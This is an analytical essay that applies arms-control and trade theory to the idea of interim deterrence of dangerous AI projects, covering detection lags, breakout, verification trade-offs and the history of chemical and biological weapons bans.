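# Deterrence as a Temporary Measure Before Lasting AI Cooperation: Lessons from Arms Control and Trade

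## Deterrence, and when restraint enforces itself

Deterrence means preventing an act by making the other side expect it to fail or to do them more harm than good. States have long relied on it against invasion and nuclear attack. Some strategists now propose that states deter dangerous AI projects by threatening one another with sabotage or economic denial, and later replace the threats with a verified agreement. The best-known version, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), dates from 2025 and relies on threats to sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance.

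Interim deterrence is deterrence meant to hold only until an agreement can wholly or mostly replace it. Governments have attempted this transition for poison gas, nuclear missiles and tariffs. Some of the resulting agreements have lasted for decades, while others collapsed within a few years. How long they last depends largely on what keeps the parties restrained when no authority stands above them. Scholars of international relations had studied this problem for decades before anybody applied it to AI.

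### What a threat can do

A government can deter an attack by punishment or by denial, a distinction the American political scientist Glenn Snyder drew around 1960. Punishment means threatening to hurt the attacker afterwards, as a nuclear power does when it promises to destroy an aggressor's cities. Denial means persuading the attacker that the attack will not work, for example by digging in troops along a border. The distinction matters because the two fail in different ways. A threat to punish deters little if the target doubts that the other side will carry it out. Denial requires less resolve but more money, since the defences have to keep up with the attacker's methods.

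Thomas Schelling, an economist who wrote much of the early theory of nuclear strategy, used the term compellence for the use of threats or pressure to make another side do something, or stop something it has already begun. Compellence is harder than deterrence. A government can deter by stating its threat and waiting, but to compel, it has to keep up pressure until the other side moves, and the other side then has to back down in full view of its own public. A threat meant to stop a weapons programme that is already years old is compellence, even if the government making the threat calls it deterrence.

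Either way, the threat has to be credible. The target must believe that the threatener would be both able and willing to carry it out, and willingness is usually what the target doubts. Once the forbidden act has happened, punishing it means spending money or losing lives without undoing the act, so a cool-headed government may decide not to, and the target can foresee this. Governments therefore try to make it hard for themselves to back down, for instance by stationing troops where an invader would have to kill them. They also need to assure the target that it will be spared if it complies, since it has no reason to comply if it expects to suffer whatever it does.

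Even a credible threat has side effects. Missiles that one state builds to deter an attack look to its neighbour much like missiles for starting one, so the neighbour builds its own. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. It can start an arms race even between two states that only want to be left alone.

A cooperative regime, meaning agreed rules with shared procedures for checking compliance and settling disputes, reduces some of these problems. When deterrence rests on threats alone, each side has to guess which actions would bring retaliation and whether the other has taken them. A treaty puts the limits in writing, and inspections give a worried government an alternative to bombing a suspicious building. The political scientist Xinyuan Dai notes that scholars since the mid-1980s have largely credited international institutions with supplying information on compliance, which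 states need before they can respond to a violation or hold it against the violator later. Regimes rarely have their own means of forcing states to comply.

### Two meanings of "self-enforcing"

Restraint therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each party prefers to keep the agreement, given what the others will do, even with no authority above them. The term covers two situations that have little in common.

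In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does best by cheating while the other holds back, but both do better if they both hold back than if they both cheat. Both cheat if they meet only once, but if they expect to keep meeting, each can respond to cheating by cheating in return, so neither may want to lose the other's future restraint for a quick gain. James Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, gives the example of spy satellites, which neither superpower had much reason to shoot down while it could expect to lose its own in return.

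In a coordination problem, nobody gains by breaking a rule that the others keep. For example, a country that invented its own air traffic rules would mostly endanger its own planes. Governments seldom need inspectors for agreements like that. The hard part is choosing one rule among several in the first place.

If an agreement solves a coordination problem, governments can dismantle the threats that led them to negotiate once it is in force. In a prisoner's dilemma, they have to keep those threats or replace them with another penalty, because the agreement still depends on what would happen if it broke down. Clever rules can sometimes turn a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination problem. In Scott Barrett's analysis of the ozone treaty, trade bans on non-members made joining worthwhile once enough other countries had joined.

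### The trench truces

The best-known example of restraint sustained by retaliation comes from the First World War. In *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), Robert Axelrod argued that infantry units in the quiet sectors of the Western Front were in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and that many of them escaped it through tacit truces. His evidence came from the sociologist Tony Ashworth, whose 1980 book drew on diaries, letters and memoirs from almost all fifty-seven British divisions.

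Axelrod treated the players as battalions of about a thousand men, facing each other across one to four hundred yards of no-man's-land. Killing enemy soldiers helped in the short run, he reasoned, because a weaker enemy would be less dangerous if a big battle came. When both sides did it, both lost men for little or no relative gain. Unlike in most fighting, the same units stayed opposite each other long enough to return a favour or an injury.

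The truces began in small ways. In November 1914 British ration parties noticed that things went quiet after dark, probably because the Germans were fetching their own food, and the men grew careless and started to chat on the way back. Bad weather also stopped the shooting, and sometimes it did not start again when the weather cleared. Commanders court-martialled several soldiers for open truces, so the men turned to unspoken arrangements, which each side maintained by showing that it could retaliate. German snipers demonstrated their accuracy by firing at one spot on a cottage wall until they had cut a hole in it. One British soldier wrote that his side never used rifle grenades unless the Germans got noisy, because three came back for every one. When a battalion rotated out, after about eight days, its men explained the local arrangements to their replacements.

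The gunners were a weak point because enemy infantry could do little to them, so they had less to lose from a fight. Their own infantry took care to be nice to the artillery's forward observers and asked them not to start trouble.

The high commands of all three armies wanted to stop the truces, but for a long time they could not detect them. Senior officers could not tell who was shooting to kill and who was shooting to avoid a reply. Whenever headquarters wanted proof of a patrol, one unit sent in a piece from a coil of German wire it kept. Headquarters then ordered raids, in which parties of ten to two hundred men entered the enemy trench to kill or capture whoever was there. A raid produced either prisoners or casualties, which the men could not fake. The other side struck back at a time and place nobody could predict, on a scale that its own headquarters controlled, and the habits that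 had kept reprisals small broke down. According to Axelrod, the British command had not intended this effect and wanted to show the French that it was doing its share. The truces ended once the decision to fight passed to people who were not in the trenches and gained nothing from the quiet.

Andrew Gelman argues in *Methodology as ideology* that soldiers who held their fire were generally not in a prisoner's dilemma, because holding fire immediately reduced their own risk. They had reason to do it even without a repeated game. The political scientist Joanne Gowa had made the same criticism in a 1986 review, as Gelman noted at the politics site Good Authority.

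Axelrod and Gelman disagree about whether a battalion gained anything by shooting first. Axelrod infers the gain from battles that might come later, which must have seemed remote to a soldier facing an enemy sniper. If Gelman is right, threats mattered less in the trenches than Axelrod thought, and much of the quiet needed no enforcement. The letters about reprisals still suggest that fear of retaliation helped keep the quiet in some places. Even there, the pattern was looser than tit-for-tat, in which each side copies the other's last move. Seiyama (2018), in *How Was the Cooperative Relationship in Trench Warfare Brought about?*, points out that attacks and reprisals continued throughout the truces without escalating, which does not fit the simple version of the theory well.

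### How long can cheating stay hidden?

Simple algebra shows what restraint depends on when it is backed by punishment. Suppose two states agree to restraint, and in each period each state either complies or cheats. A state gets T if it cheats while the other complies, R if both comply, and P once both have abandoned the agreement, where T > R > P. Each state values next period's payoff at a fraction d of this period's, so d is close to 1 when states are patient. A state discovers the other's cheating after k periods (the detection lag) and then stops complying for good.

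A state that keeps the agreement gets R in every period, worth R/(1 − d) in total. A state that cheats gets T for k periods and P for ever after, worth [T(1 − d^k) + P·d^k]/(1 − d). Compliance is at least as good as cheating when

d^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The left side is the weight a state gives to everything that happens after its cheating is discovered. The right side compares what the state gains per period by cheating with how much worse off it becomes once the other side finds out.

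With illustrative values of T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and d = 0.9, the right side is 2/4, or 0.5. Since 0.9^6 is about 0.53 and 0.9^7 is about 0.48, restraint holds with a detection lag of six periods but fails with seven.

If a deterrent makes the aftermath of cheating worse, lowering P from 1 to −1, the right side falls to 2/6, or a third. Restraint then holds for lags of up to ten, since 0.9^10 is about 0.35, while 0.9^11 is about 0.31 and falls below a third.

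That is the appeal of interim deterrence. Its main danger, by the same calculation, is that restraint can fail once the threat is lifted. Suppose that a violation would take eight periods to detect. The parties hold back while the threat is in place, but without it the longest tolerable lag drops back to six periods. Each party then does better by cheating, even though nobody's intentions have changed and nobody has broken a promise. Lifting the threat is safe only if better verification has first cut the lag to six periods or fewer, or if something else has made cheating less attractive.

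Fearon derives the same condition in continuous time, but he counts the delay until the other side can respond as well as the delay until it notices. If a violation is noticed after four periods and answered after three more, the would-be cheat faces a lag of seven. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank whose paper is openly sceptical of arms control, claims that the US government is typically reluctant to confront violators and keeps observing agreements long after opponents have stopped. The institute is an interested party, but the incentive it describes is real, since a government that has invested in a treaty may prefer not to find out that the treaty has failed.

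Permanent punishment is also a strong assumption. Fearon adopts it for convenience and says his main results do not depend on it. Governments forgive or get distracted, and a punishment that everyone expects to be short deters less than the formula implies.

### Breakout

The calculation so far assumes that the victim can always retaliate. A breakout is a defection that removes this ability by winning a decisive advantage before the others can respond, so the prospect of retaliation may do very little to deter it.

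Keep the original payoffs and a detection lag of a single period, which is excellent verification. Let cheating succeed outright with probability q, in which case the cheat enjoys a payoff of 10 in every period from then on. If the attempt fails, the cheat gets 5 for one period and 1 afterwards, which averages out at 1.4 a period once discounting has done its work (5 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.9). Restraint is worth 3 a period. So it holds only if

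3 ≥ 1.4(1 − q) + 10q,

which means that q must stay below about 19 percent. Patience, the usual remedy in this theory, barely helps. With d so close to 1 that the single period of gain no longer counts, the ceiling rises to about 22 percent, because a patient state gives as much weight to a lasting prize as to a lasting penalty.

Longer lags and heavier penalties shift the ceiling a good deal more, as the same formula shows for other values.

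| Detection lag | Highest tolerable chance of breakout, P = 1 | Highest tolerable chance of breakout, P = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 period | 19% | 33% |
| 3 periods | 12% | 25% |
| 6 periods | 2% | 15% |

These figures probably make long lags look less harmful than they are, since a project that stays hidden longer is also more likely to succeed. A heavier penalty hurts only a cheat who fails. Lowering q itself requires denial, which means the other side must be able to detect the project and wreck or slow it before it is finished.

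In a civil war, a faction that agrees to share power and then seizes the army may eliminate its partners in one stroke. Fearon notes that tit-for-tat may be useless for policing power-sharing agreements, because the victims cannot retaliate.

### Why a long future can delay a deal

Using fixed payoffs R and P assumes that the terms of the agreement are already settled. Governments have to negotiate those terms first, and Fearon shows that patience, which makes an agreement easier to enforce, can also make it harder to reach. In his model, two states both prefer either of two deals to no deal, but each favors a different one. Each holds out in the hope that the other will give way, even though both are worse off while they wait. The longer they expect the deal to last, the more each gains from getting the one it favors and the less another year of waiting matters.

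In his example, the better deal is worth about 20 percent more than the worse one, and leaders discount the future at 10 percent a year. In the slowest of the model's possible outcomes, they take one year on average to reach agreement and have about a 63 percent chance of reaching it within a year. By the same formula, the average wait would be two years at a discount rate of 5 percent and ten years at 1 percent.

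Fearon thinks the early Cold War fits his model. John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, wrote in June 1955 that the Soviet economy could not keep matching American military output, and that the greater potential of the United States was a bargaining power that "should not be cheaply relinquished". Dulles seems to have been holding out for better terms. Matthew Evangelista, whose research Fearon draws on, concluded instead that most American officials preferred an unrestrained race to any agreement they could imagine getting. It is hard to choose between the two accounts, because a government holding out for a better deal and a government that wants no deal act the same way until the offers improve. Fearon also concedes that his model allows only two possible deals, and that bargaining theory has no clear result about delay when there are endless possible compromises.

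The prediction is still a problem for interim deterrence. Standoffs end sooner when each day without an agreement does more harm. A deterrent that both sides can tolerate makes the talks less urgent, so the interim may continue.

The state that suffers less from waiting also tends to get better terms, and unequal terms make restraint more fragile. If mutual restraint in the worked example with P = 1 gives one state 4 and the other 2, instead of 3 each, the state with 2 has more to gain from cheating and less to lose. For that state, restraint fails at a lag of three periods, whereas it held at lags of up to six under the even split.

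Extending this line of work, the political scientist Tingley finds that actors who expect their bargaining position to weaken have more reason to choose a costly fight now, and that this reason grows stronger the more they value the future.

### Promises that cost little

International lawyers often object that worry about cheating is overdone, because states mostly keep their treaties and hardly anybody punishes violations. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, agree that compliance is high but don't accept that conclusion, because states choose which treaties to sign. They compare this to a school orchestra that has lost most of its rehearsal time but still makes few mistakes because it has switched to easier music. The relevant measure is a treaty's depth, by which they mean how far it makes states depart from what they would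 have done anyway.

Their illustration uses tariffs, which the economists Kyle Bagwell and Robert Staiger also model as a prisoner's dilemma between governments. Without a treaty, two countries each charge a 100 percent tariff. The threat of two periods of punishment is enough to sustain an agreement to cut tariffs by 5 percent. Even permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut deeper than about 37 percent, because a country would then gain more from cheating than it would lose from the punishment. In the condition for restraint, T barely exceeds R under a shallow treaty, so the right side of the inequality is close to zero and the treaty can hold with nearly any detection lag.

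They draw examples from arms control, such as the SALT II treaty of 1979, which left room for American and Soviet nuclear weapons to increase by 50 to 70 percent. They admit that some treaties from the end of the Cold War made deep cuts without providing for enforcement, but suggest that the comparison is unfair because the Soviet political system that would have built the extra weapons no longer existed. That may be so, but explaining away counterexamples in this way also makes the argument harder to refute.

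Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes had already made the opposing case in *On Compliance* (1993). They argue that governments would not put so much effort into drafting and monitoring treaties unless they expected to be bound by them. In their view, states usually fall short because of vague wording, lack of capacity, or social or economic change that nobody controlled, and deliberate cheating is the exception. They therefore recommend help and consultation, and argue that a treaty regime needs an acceptable level of overall compliance, not strict compliance. In related work, they also argue that openness itself deters violations, because a state that expects others to discover its violation expects to gain less from it, whether or not sanctions follow.

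Downs and colleagues describe two cases that test this. The Washington Naval Treaty, which came into force in 1923, limited the tonnage of warships. The American carriers Lexington and Saratoga were close to 36,000 tons each, against a limit of 33,000, and a Japanese and an Italian cruiser each exceeded their announced size by 20 percent. Neither vague wording nor lack of capacity explains a 20 percent excess. The United States missed most of the Japanese violations, and domestic politics hindered a response to those that officials knew of or suspected.

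Oil tankers are a more successful case. From 1954 to 1978, the rules limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, where almost nobody was watching, and discharges ran at three to thirty times the legal limit. New rules agreed in 1978 required separate ballast tanks, which cost money and took up cargo space but which anyone in port could check. Port authorities could detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, costing its operator about $20,000 a day. Compliance became nearly perfect. Chayes and Chayes can fairly cite the visibility of the tanks as evidence for transparency. But because port authorities could also detain ships, the case doesn't show that visibility alone would have been enough.

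The managerial view, as its critics call it, is probably right about most treaties, which require little. For demanding treaties, the critics predict that compliance will slip unless penalties grow as the required cuts deepen. But even Downs and colleagues think that changes in technology, prices, governments and ideas have produced more cooperation than all enforcement and dispute settlement combined. Nobody knows a reliable way to bring about such changes, but they can make a threat unnecessary, which better treaty wording cannot do.

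### Inspections that show too much

States could shorten the detection lag by letting the other side inspect them, but they seldom do. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that this is because inspectors checking for banned weapons also learn where the legal ones are, how good they are and how best to attack them.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state might secretly arm while another watches it and makes offers. A workable deal has to meet two requirements at once. The transparency requirement is that monitoring must be good enough that secret arming would probably be discovered before the arming state benefited from it. The security requirement is that monitoring must not give the watching state such a military advantage that it would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. Suppose reassurance takes a 70 percent chance of catching a violation, but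 any inspection that catches more than 50 percent also reveals too much. Then no level of inspection meets both requirements, and both states pay for an arms race they would rather avoid. Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that the main results hold when both states can arm.

Under the model, deals need no inspectors if a state can see enough by its own means, such as satellites or spies. Otherwise, a deal depends on how much else the inspectors would see. Large factories for bomb material are few and hard to disguise. Turning that material into a weapon is quick, small-scale work that could go on at many military bases, so policing it means opening those bases to inspectors. Warships are easier to limit than cyber weapons of similar impact because ships are big and do not resemble civilian goods. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) add in *Dual Use Deception* that states do not want to restrict a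 technology's valuable civilian uses in order to control its military ones.

When the American diplomat Averell Harriman assured Nikita Khrushchev that inspectors would not spy, Khrushchev answered, as Fearon quotes him, "You can't stop the mouse from going for the cheese."

Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's most telling case. Saddam Hussein's government had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections. They argue that it did so because it believed the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow it. The United States could never be sure that the programmes had ended, and it invaded in 2003. The model assumes that a state monitoring another never detects a violation that hasn't occurred. In 2002, American intelligence wrongly concluded that Iraq was committing violations, almost entirely on presumption, so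 false alarms are a further danger beyond the one in the model.

Their reading of the naval treaty is less well supported. They hold that its limits on big warships succeeded between the wars because espionage was enough to verify them. But Downs and colleagues, drawing on other historians, report that the United States failed to detect most Japanese violations. Both may be true if governments overestimated how much they could detect, but in that case mistaken confidence, rather than verification, would have sustained the treaty.

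Surprisingly, their model also implies that if inspections carried no military risk, a deal would always be possible, however large the temptation to cheat and however slow the response. With perfect monitoring, a state that cheats leaves both sides where they would have been with no deal, and until then both have saved the cost of arming. This is a reason to be less pessimistic than the breakout calculation suggests, but only if the watching state has not let its ability to respond decline because it trusted the agreement.

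Adversaries can agree on arms control despite secrecy. According to the New Books Network's summary of *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Vaynman argues that uncertainty from domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader or social unrest, can make such agreements possible.

### What to ask of each case

Existing treaties are a biased sample. Fearon points out that states bargain seriously mostly where they already expect to be able to monitor and enforce the result, so the historical record overrepresents manageable problems. A long-lived agreement may have lasted because the threat behind it never went away, or because it required no concessions that anyone minded making.

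What was the threat, and would the side making it have carried it out? What replaced it? If another penalty replaced the threat, such as lost trade, the parties were still in a prisoner's dilemma, and the penalty had to outweigh the gain from defecting. If nothing replaced it and the restraint held anyway, either the threat had never mattered much or the parties had stopped wanting what they gave up.

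How did the parties find out about cheating, how long did it take, and what else did the inspectors get to see? Who gained from staying in the arrangement? That has to include everyone with the power to wreck it, which is why the infantry were polite to the gunners. Last, if the arrangement ended, what ended it? The cause could have been a secret violation, a breakout, a quarrel over terms, or an order from people who had no stake in the peace, and better verification would have prevented only some of these.

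## Chemical weapons: from threats of retaliation to a verified ban

Poison gas killed around 90,000 people in the First World War. In 1925 governments agreed in Geneva not to use it in war again, but the larger powers then stockpiled it for decades so that they could retaliate if another country did. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 required its members to destroy their stockpiles and set up an inspectorate to check that they had. The move from threats of retaliation to a verified ban took about seventy years, and nobody was directing it for much of that time.

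### A promise not to go first

The ban owes much to luck. *Norms and Deterrence*, by the political scientists Price and Tannenwald, traces it to the Hague Conference of 1899, where delegates outlawed shells that spread asphyxiating gas. No such shell existed yet, and they agreed largely because they thought the clause hardly mattered. After the First World War, the chemical industry wanted tariffs and the armies' gas departments wanted to survive, so both exaggerated what gas could do. Their exaggerations instead revived calls for a ban. At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, a subcommittee of experts unanimously advised treating gas like any other weapon, but the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, pushed through a complete ban on first use. His treaty never came into effect, but the negotiators at Geneva built on its clause.

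The Geneva Protocol banned the use of gas and germs in war but left states free to make and store both. NTI, an American non-profit that works on weapons of mass destruction, points out that it had no verification mechanism. Many governments narrowed the protocol further with reservations. France declared in 1926 that it would be bound only towards other parties, and no longer towards any enemy that broke the ban or whose allies did. Britain and the Soviet Union followed. Between such states, the protocol amounted to a promise not to use gas first.

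A victim of a chemical attack could lawfully retaliate in kind, but only if it had chemical weapons of its own, so the agreement relied on stockpiles. In terms of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a large gas attack would be detected almost immediately, and the weapons needed to punish it were already in storage.

States without their own chemical weapons got little protection from the protocol. Italy, a party to it, used mustard gas in 1935 and 1936 against Ethiopia, which was also a party but had no gas. The League of Nations had imposed sanctions on Italy over the invasion, but they left out oil, and the League lifted them in July 1936. Japan, which had signed the protocol but not ratified it, used gas in China from 1937. Crews are still destroying the munitions its army left behind, and China says Japan has missed four deadlines, according to *China urges Japan to accelerate destruction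 of abandoned chemical weapons* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

### Why the European armies held back

Britain and Germany exchanged pledges in 1939 not to use gas first. Both still expected gas attacks and prepared for them, but neither used gas on the battlefield against the other in nearly six years of war. According to Price and Tannenwald, historians mostly agree that fear of retaliation, public and legal revulsion, and armies that were not ready all contributed, but disagree about how much each mattered.

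Japan's conduct is good evidence that fear of retaliation deterred gas attacks. Japan gassed Chinese troops for years but never used gas on any significant scale against American forces, who could retaliate in kind. In June 1942, Franklin Roosevelt threatened to retaliate if Japan kept gassing the Chinese. Japan did not believe him and continued, and he did not retaliate. A threat to retaliate for an attack on someone else is harder to believe.

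Fear of Allied nerve agents that did not exist deterred Germany from using its own. Germany made about 12,000 tonnes of tabun, a nerve agent the Allies knew nothing about. When Hitler asked about using it in 1943, Otto Ambros, an industrial chemist, told him that the Allies could probably make nerve agents too.

Such threats also frightened people on the side that made them. In 1942 Churchill promised Stalin that Britain would use gas on Germany if Germany used it on the Soviet Union. Legro (1994) recounts in *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II* that the British chiefs of staff were appalled, partly because they could not check a Soviet claim of attack. A false report could therefore have started a gas war.

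Germany refrained from using gas early in the war partly because it was not ready. Legro (2000) notes in *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?* that many of the newest German agents were not yet in deliverable form when the war began. Raw materials then ran short, and early victories made gas seem unnecessary. But armies rarely stay unready for weapons they want, and Price and Tannenwald argue that moral and legal opposition had kept gas from becoming a standard weapon.

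Legro explains the lack of interest differently, arguing that gas did not suit the way either army liked to fight. British officers resented the civilian chemists who came with it, and the air force did not want gas to take up room in its bombers. German doctrine relied on fast movement, but gas clogs supply lines and slows an advance. He uses this mismatch to explain why a series of accidents never escalated.

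In 1939 Polish troops defending a bridge at Jaslo used mustard gas and killed several Germans. The German military assumed, correctly, that the Polish high command had not ordered it, and General Halder stopped the Foreign Ministry from using the incident as propaganda. Two years later, twelve German soldiers on the Soviet front suffered mustard gas wounds, and their superiors concluded that perhaps a single gas bomb had fallen. In December 1943 German aircraft bombed the Italian harbour of Bari and hit an American ship carrying 2,000 mustard gas bombs. About 1,000 civilians died, as well as soldiers, many from the contaminated air and water. The Allies tried to cover it up. At Anzio a German shell hit an Allied depot and sent a cloud of gas towards the German lines. The Allied commander told his opponent, who believed him, that it was an accident.

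These incidents do not separate culture from fear as clearly as Legro suggests, because a general who dreads a gas war will also overlook a provocation, and Halder seems to have dreaded one. When Britain ignored reports in 1942 that Japan had used gas, the army's stated reason was that India was vulnerable. Legro's better evidence comes from 1944, when India was no longer at risk and the chiefs of staff still refused to accept that Japan had used gas. That July, Churchill asked them to consider drenching German cities with gas. They advised against it, and he gave up, complaining that he could not take on "the parsons and the warriors at the same time".

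Price's work examines moral opposition to gas. He and Tannenwald list cases in which one side could have used gas without fearing gas attacks in return, including Korea, Algeria and the American assaults on Japanese troops in caves on Pacific islands. They also ask why governments that accepted firebombing would especially dread gas, unless people had already come to regard it as different.

Yet the German state murdered well over a million prisoners with gas in its extermination camps, so moral horror can hardly have restrained its leaders from using it in battle. The taboo was also selective, as Price and Tannenwald admit. Italian officials argued that Ethiopia did not deserve to rank as a civilised nation. The Ethiopian case is hard to interpret because Ethiopia was both excluded from the Europeans' rules and unable to retaliate. The Pacific is a better test, and something other than fear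 of retaliation played a part there. Price and Tannenwald also list Vietnam, but it is a case of restraint only if tear gas is not counted as a chemical weapon, since American troops used a great deal of it to drive people out of bunkers.

In Europe, fear of retaliation probably stopped anyone who was tempted to use chemical weapons. Stigma and the military's distaste for these weapons made that temptation rarer, so the fear did not have to be very strong.

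### Germs, with nobody checking

Richard Nixon gave up American biological weapons in November 1969 without asking for anything in return. Officials doubted that the weapons were much use in battle, and they worried that American research would show poorer states how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The United States could also still deter a biological attack with nuclear weapons, and Nixon's speechwriter William Safire recalled him saying that it would respond to one that way.

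The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but its members did not set up an inspectorate. A state that suspected another of a violation could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet government joined the Biological Weapons Convention and expanded its own biological weapons programme at about the same time. It hid much of the work inside Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian organisation, and the programme grew to employ tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk leaked anthrax spores, and at least 66 people died. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, an explanation that some respected American scientists found plausible. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only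 in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992.

The detection lag, from the treaty's entry into force to Pasechnik's defection, was more than fourteen years. At the discount factor of 0.9 used earlier, a state gives less than a quarter of the total weight to everything after fourteen years (0.9^14 ≈ 0.23). The penalty was also slight, because Britain and the United States did not want to weaken Mikhail Gorbachev and so raised the matter privately. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who defected in 1992, later wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. Without inspectors, neither government could reassure the other even when it was telling the truth.

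Members spent years negotiating an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing in part that inspectors would learn commercial and defence secrets without catching cheats. The treaty, which has 189 parties, still has no inspectorate.

### From Iraqi gas to a deal

Iraq used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iranian troops in the 1980s, and United Nations investigators confirmed chemical attacks in 1984. The Security Council condemned the use of gas but imposed no penalty. In March 1988 Iraqi aircraft gassed the Kurdish town of Halabja, killing up to 5,000 people. Iraq did not admit to using gas until that year, when its foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, acknowledged it to critics.

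Price and Tannenwald see the evasions as a sign that the norm had grown stronger. In the 1920s an American senator could still defend gas as kinder than shrapnel, but Iraq did not try that argument. They may be right about what states could openly defend, but the norm did little to protect the Iranians. In 1998 Iran told other governments that it had begun developing a chemical capability as a deterrent late in the war and dropped it after the ceasefire. States meeting in Paris in January 1989 reaffirmed the protocol, according to NTI's *Geneva Protocol*.

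Meanwhile, the United States had started making chemical weapons for the first time since 1969. In December 1987 it began to assemble binary shells, in which two less dangerous chemicals mix in flight to form a nerve agent. The Reagan administration argued that the Soviet Union would not negotiate seriously without this pressure.

Gorbachev announced in April 1987 that the Soviet Union had stopped making chemical weapons, and in August his government accepted mandatory inspections at short notice, which Soviet diplomats had long treated as licensed spying. Both concessions came before the United States had made any new chemical shells, so the shells themselves cannot have caused them. But Congress had already voted money for production, and the prospect may have had some effect. Gorbachev was also making concessions on inspection in other arms talks, which suggests that the change of leadership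 in Moscow mattered more.

In June 1990 Mikhail Gorbachev and George H. W. Bush signed an accord to stop production and cut each side's stockpile to 5,000 tonnes. The Soviet Union had declared about 40,000 tonnes, and the United States held nearly 30,000. The accord never came into force, but American production ended, and the two largest owners had committed to destroying most of their stockpiles.

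The American negotiating position was still an obstacle because the United States wanted to keep 2 percent of its stockpile, and the right to retaliate in kind, until every state capable of making chemical weapons had joined the treaty. In May 1991 Bush dropped both demands. He had just fought a war against Iraq, which had chemical weapons but did not use them against his forces. In January he had warned Saddam Hussein that using them would bring the strongest possible response. Historians still dispute how much the warning influenced Iraq, but it at least showed that the United States could threaten a chemical power without relying on its own chemical weapons. After that, the stockpile had little value, even as a deterrent.

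### How the ban works

The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and came into force in April 1997. Its 193 members undertake "never under any circumstances" to make, hold or use chemical weapons. As *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2026) explains, that wording binds a state whatever its enemies do, so even the victim of a gas attack may no longer reply with gas. Most parties have withdrawn their old reservations to match.

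A new member has thirty days to declare any chemical weapons and the plants that made them. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) check the declaration on site and secure the weapons. The member must then destroy them, normally at its own expense, while inspectors watch. It must also destroy the production plants or convert them to peaceful use.

A second set of rules stops members from starting again. The convention sorts dangerous chemicals into three schedules by how useful they are for weapons and how much legitimate industry needs them. Companies that handle more than set amounts must report it, and inspectors visit some of them. The 2027 budget pays for 241 visits, according to the British Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*. Members also restrict trade in scheduled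 chemicals with countries outside the treaty, which gives those countries and their chemical companies a reason to want membership.

Routine visits cover only declared sites. If a member suspects that another is hiding something, it can demand a challenge inspection anywhere on the other's territory. The organisation's Executive Council can block the request only by a three-quarters vote within twelve hours. As a compromise, the host may limit what inspectors learn by covering sensitive equipment or restricting which rooms they enter. No member requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first twenty-five years. A government that did so would risk exposing its intelligence sources, being publicly wrong, and facing a challenge in return.

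The treaty's main success has been the supervised destruction of declared stockpiles. Eight states declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents. Russia destroyed the last of its stockpile in 2017, and the United States finished on 7 July 2023, eleven years after the final deadline of 2012. The delays came mostly from cost, technical problems and residents who did not want incinerators nearby, and other governments helped pay for the Russian work. The managerial view of compliance fits this demanding treaty fairly well, which is unusual, but it fits less well where a member wanted to keep using chemical weapons.

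### Syria and Russia

In August 2013 a sarin attack on Eastern Ghouta, outside Damascus, killed more than 1,000 people, and the United States prepared to bomb Syria. Bashar al-Assad's government then joined the convention under American and Russian pressure, which averted the strikes (The National, *Syria regains voting rights at UN chemical weapons watchdog*, 2026). This compellence worked fast, and within a year about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals had left the country. Price (2013) argued that the attack had reinforced the taboo, since both sides denied responsibility and governments everywhere condemned it.

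But Assad kept part of his arsenal hidden, and his air force later attacked with sarin and with chlorine, an ordinary industrial chemical. At first, the OPCW could say only whether someone had used a chemical weapon. In 2018 its members voted, over Russian opposition, to let it name the culprits. In 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights, the first such penalty for any member, according to the Associated Press's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026).

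The inspectors got proper access only after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. In May 2026 the new authorities reported finding 54 aerial bombs and 25 surface-to-surface munitions (Karabacak, 2026, *Syria says Assad-era chemical weapons remnants found*). The OPCW restored Syria's vote in July, and in August its inspectors verified the destruction of 42 bombs. All 42 were unfilled, as Defence24's *Assad’s chemical legacy* points out, and 19 of the 26 questions about Syria's original declaration remain open. Syria had declared 26 sites, but a UN official told the Security Council in January that more than 100 others may have been involved (United Nations, *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria’s Chemical Weapons*).

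Munitions therefore stayed hidden for more than twelve years in a country that inspectors had visited many times. Routine verification works well on what a government declares but is much weaker at finding what it doesn't. The treaty provides for challenge inspections in this situation, but no member requested one.

Russia is a harder problem, because other countries cannot threaten it as they threatened Assad. Britain holds it responsible for the 2018 poisonings in Salisbury with Novichok, a Soviet-designed nerve agent. A British woman, Dawn Sturgess, died as a result. Britain also blames Russia for poisoning the opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a related agent in 2020, and thinks it highly likely that Russia killed him in 2024 with the toxin epibatidine. Russia denies using chemical weapons. After Salisbury, more than twenty governments expelled Russian diplomats, and in 2019 the convention's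 members added Novichok agents to the most restricted schedule.

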